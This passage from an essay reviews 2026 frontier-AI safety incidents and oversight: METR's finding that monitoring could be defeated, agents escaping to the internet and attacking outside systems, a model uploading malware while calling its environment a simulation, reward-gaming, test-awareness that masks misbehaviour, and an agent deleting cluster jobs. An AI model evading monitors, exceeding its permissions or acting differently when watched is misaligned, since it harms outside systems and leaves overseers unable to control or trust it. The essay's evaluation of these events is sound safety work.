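The broadest outside review is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust against a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

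The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and a model could disable or fool it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its researcher at Anthropic defeated the monitoring with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought defeating the monitors would be very hard for them.

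The Hugging Face attack four months later fits the first half of METR's conclusion, since hundreds of agents worked together for days without OpenAI knowing. It is weaker evidence about the second half, because OpenAI had no active investigation for the agents to hide from.

METR's findings may also be slightly generous. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the project without the public finding out, and METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main question. It says it did so partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies.

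Anthropic's Risk Reports are frank. In August it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did so even though it thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low".

The report also revealed failures that outsiders would probably never have discovered. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse were off for contractors who rate the models' answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The fault also stopped Anthropic from recording what the safeguards would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

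In another case, an agent that the monitoring system did not cover deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes this openness and admits he was wrong to doubt the reports' value. But he questions Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would notice if a model were seriously misaligned. Claude had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test sessions and broke into real systems in a few of them, and Anthropic noticed only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

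The incidents happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled very lightly. Sampling often misses rare problems. A monitor that checks one session in 100 will almost certainly see a problem that occurs in 1,000 sessions, but if the problem occurs in only seven, the chance that the monitor checks any of them is about 7%.

Mowshowitz's doubts turned out to be justified. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident among them that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This search is much more reassuring than the original monitoring, but it took place long after the harm.

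Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, and the safeguards on the public version of the model would have stopped all three. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. Mythos repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The results probably overstate how well the new blocking system works, because Anthropic built it after learning what had happened.

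### What testing before release changed

Testing before release has changed some major decisions. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. Better test scores are of little use unless behaviour in real use also improves, and OpenAI reported in July that when a model improved on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely with customers.

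However, Anthropic got no warning about Mythos 5 from its audits. The three incidents involved six sessions out of roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 similar test sessions would have a 96% chance of showing nothing wrong.

But the behaviour was rare only because the circumstances that led to it were rare. When Anthropic recreated them, with mixed signs of whether the environment was real and no legitimate way to finish the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Anthropic now tests this combination, which nobody had thought to do before. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a bad result. Both did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real one.

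Anthropic has better evidence about where such behaviour comes from. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly.

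This is a strong argument for the dull work of repairing training environments. The experiment shows that the repairs Anthropic made in the spring addressed a real cause of misalignment, though not necessarily the only one. It can't show how much harm they prevented, because Anthropic used a much higher concentration of bad environments than an ordinary training run would have.

In OpenAI's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but it also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to trust. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it thinks they are real and 2% when it recognises a test. If it goes from recognising a quarter of tests to recognising three quarters, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 4%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't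 changed. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better behaved, but OpenAI would need evidence from real use to show by how much.

Outside testing could help with this, but it is voluntary. Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions weeks earlier.

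### Whether research or the incident made the difference

OpenAI announced its wider monitoring 30 days after it began responding to the Hugging Face attack. It could move that fast partly because it had monitored coding agents for some time and knew a lot about reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic likewise adapted monitoring and training tools that it had improved over several generations of models.

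The changes in August mostly expanded monitoring coverage. OpenAI could presumably have monitored its hacking tests in June if it had been willing to pay for the computing power and do the engineering. Research made the expansion possible, and the attack seems to have persuaded the company to pay for it. Without the research, OpenAI would have had to choose between a much longer pause and restarting with weaker safeguards.

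Anthropic's spring effort is the main counterexample, because the company spent heavily on safeguards before any public incident. It says it acted because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and because its staff were using far more autonomous agents. A frightening enough capability can apparently also lead a developer to spend heavily on safeguards.

This supports Shlegeris's recommendation to do research before anyone wants it. It also suggests that counting the safeguards a company uses in a year without incidents will understate the research's value, much of which comes in the few weeks after something goes wrong.

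### Did the failure that escaped do more?

Kulveit worried that control would prevent the small disasters that make people act. Comparing the 2026 failures that harmed outsiders with those that companies caught themselves gives a rough test of this concern.

| Failure | How it came to light | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview games its rewards, February** | Anthropic's staff noticed | Discarded three days of training, and later froze changes to its training environments for a month |
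| **OpenAI agents reach the internet, May** | One internal team noticed | Kept training |
| **Gemini hacks three companies, May** | Google told the public in September, after a newspaper asked | Announced no pause |
| **OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July** | Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Paused some training and greatly expanded monitoring |
| **Claude models break into outside systems, from January** | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Stopped its hacking tests the same day and paused some training |
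| **OpenAI model contacts a chatbot, September** | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert | Halted frontier training for 11 days |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra oversteps its permissions, September** | OpenAI's tests before release | Cancelled the release |

The two OpenAI cases from May and July fit Kulveit's argument well. In both, similar agents got around similar restrictions, but OpenAI took major action only after the agents had attacked someone outside the company.

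The attack also prompted action elsewhere, which would not have happened if OpenAI had caught and fixed the problem privately. Anthropic began reviewing its tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Senator Sanders cited the attack in a letter asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to keep their promises and pause (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

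The other reading is that companies will act on what they find themselves. Anthropic's work in the spring, OpenAI's September halt and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra all followed problems the companies had caught themselves, and Anthropic's November delay followed no incident. Google announced no pause after Gemini's attacks, so harm to outsiders was not always enough to prompt one.

Most of the evidence for this second reading comes from after July, when the Hugging Face attack may have made everyone more cautious. Before July, the table lists one company that acted on a failure it caught and one that didn't. Even that comparison is unfair to OpenAI's leaders, because the May warning apparently never reached them.

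The cases also differ in severity, and companies choose which ones to reveal. Anthropic described its spring work only at the end of August, when it had good reason to show it had been careful. If another company caught a failure and did nothing, outsiders would probably never hear about it. Selective disclosure makes companies look more responsive to private warnings than they are.

The record shows that a company can take expensive action without a public disaster, and that harm to outsiders doesn't guarantee such action. The Hugging Face attack almost certainly produced more action across the industry than any failure caught in private, but that doesn't mean less monitoring would have been better. In September, OpenAI halted its training and told the public after its monitoring caught a minor escape. If companies reliably did that, people could have the warnings without the attacks. But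 one case after a major scare isn't enough to show that they will.

### As models become more capable

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes the best case for continuing this kind of work. It compares audits and monitoring to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. No single bumper has to be reliable, because a model would have to get past about half a dozen. Anthropic took much the same approach of catching a problem, rewinding and trying again when it rolled back Mythos Preview's training in February.

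The essay acknowledges a danger in trying again. A developer that retrains until a model passes may end up with one that is good at passing. Suppose each attempt has a chance *g* of producing an aligned model, which always passes, and the tests miss a misaligned model with probability *m*. If the developer continues until a model passes, then:

chance that the final model is misaligned = (1 − g) × m / (g + (1 − g) × m)

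If tests miss 5% of misaligned models and half of all attempts to train an aligned model succeed, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. With the same tests, that chance rises to about 49% if only one attempt in 20 succeeds. Relying on good tests is therefore reasonable only if alignment is fairly easy. These figures assume that the tests stay equally good, but repeated attempts may select for misalignment that the tests miss.

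*Putting up Bumpers* predicts that the approach will start failing once models reason substantially better than people, because existing training methods may no longer align them and they may get past the tests in ways no human tester could anticipate. The hope is that earlier models will be able to do much of the safety research by then. This plan faces Wentworth's problem of how anyone would check the research.

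Safety researchers may also have less time to prepare for each jump in capability. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. If safety work doesn't speed up as well, researchers will have about half as long to prepare between jumps.

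Developers could measure the value of incremental work much better than they do now. An outside team could plant simulated misconduct in ordinary internal traffic, without telling the people who run the monitoring, and publish how much of it the monitoring caught. If the monitoring caught all of 300 independent attempts, the team could be about 95% confident that the miss rate for that kind of misconduct was below 1%. The team would have to keep inventing new kinds of misconduct, because tests that covered only what people had thought of did not catch the Mythos 5 incident.

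A similar method could help interpret the 18,000 security issues. Two teams could search the same system separately. If one found 100 flaws, the other found 80, and 40 were on both lists, the total would be roughly 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The teams would have found 140 different flaws, leaving about 60 undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to overlook the same things, as two copies of one model probably would.

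After a real incident, investigators could measure how long a warning took to reach someone who could stop the work. They could also check whether the fix removed the cause, partly by recreating the incident with later models, including variations of the incident the developer hasn't seen.
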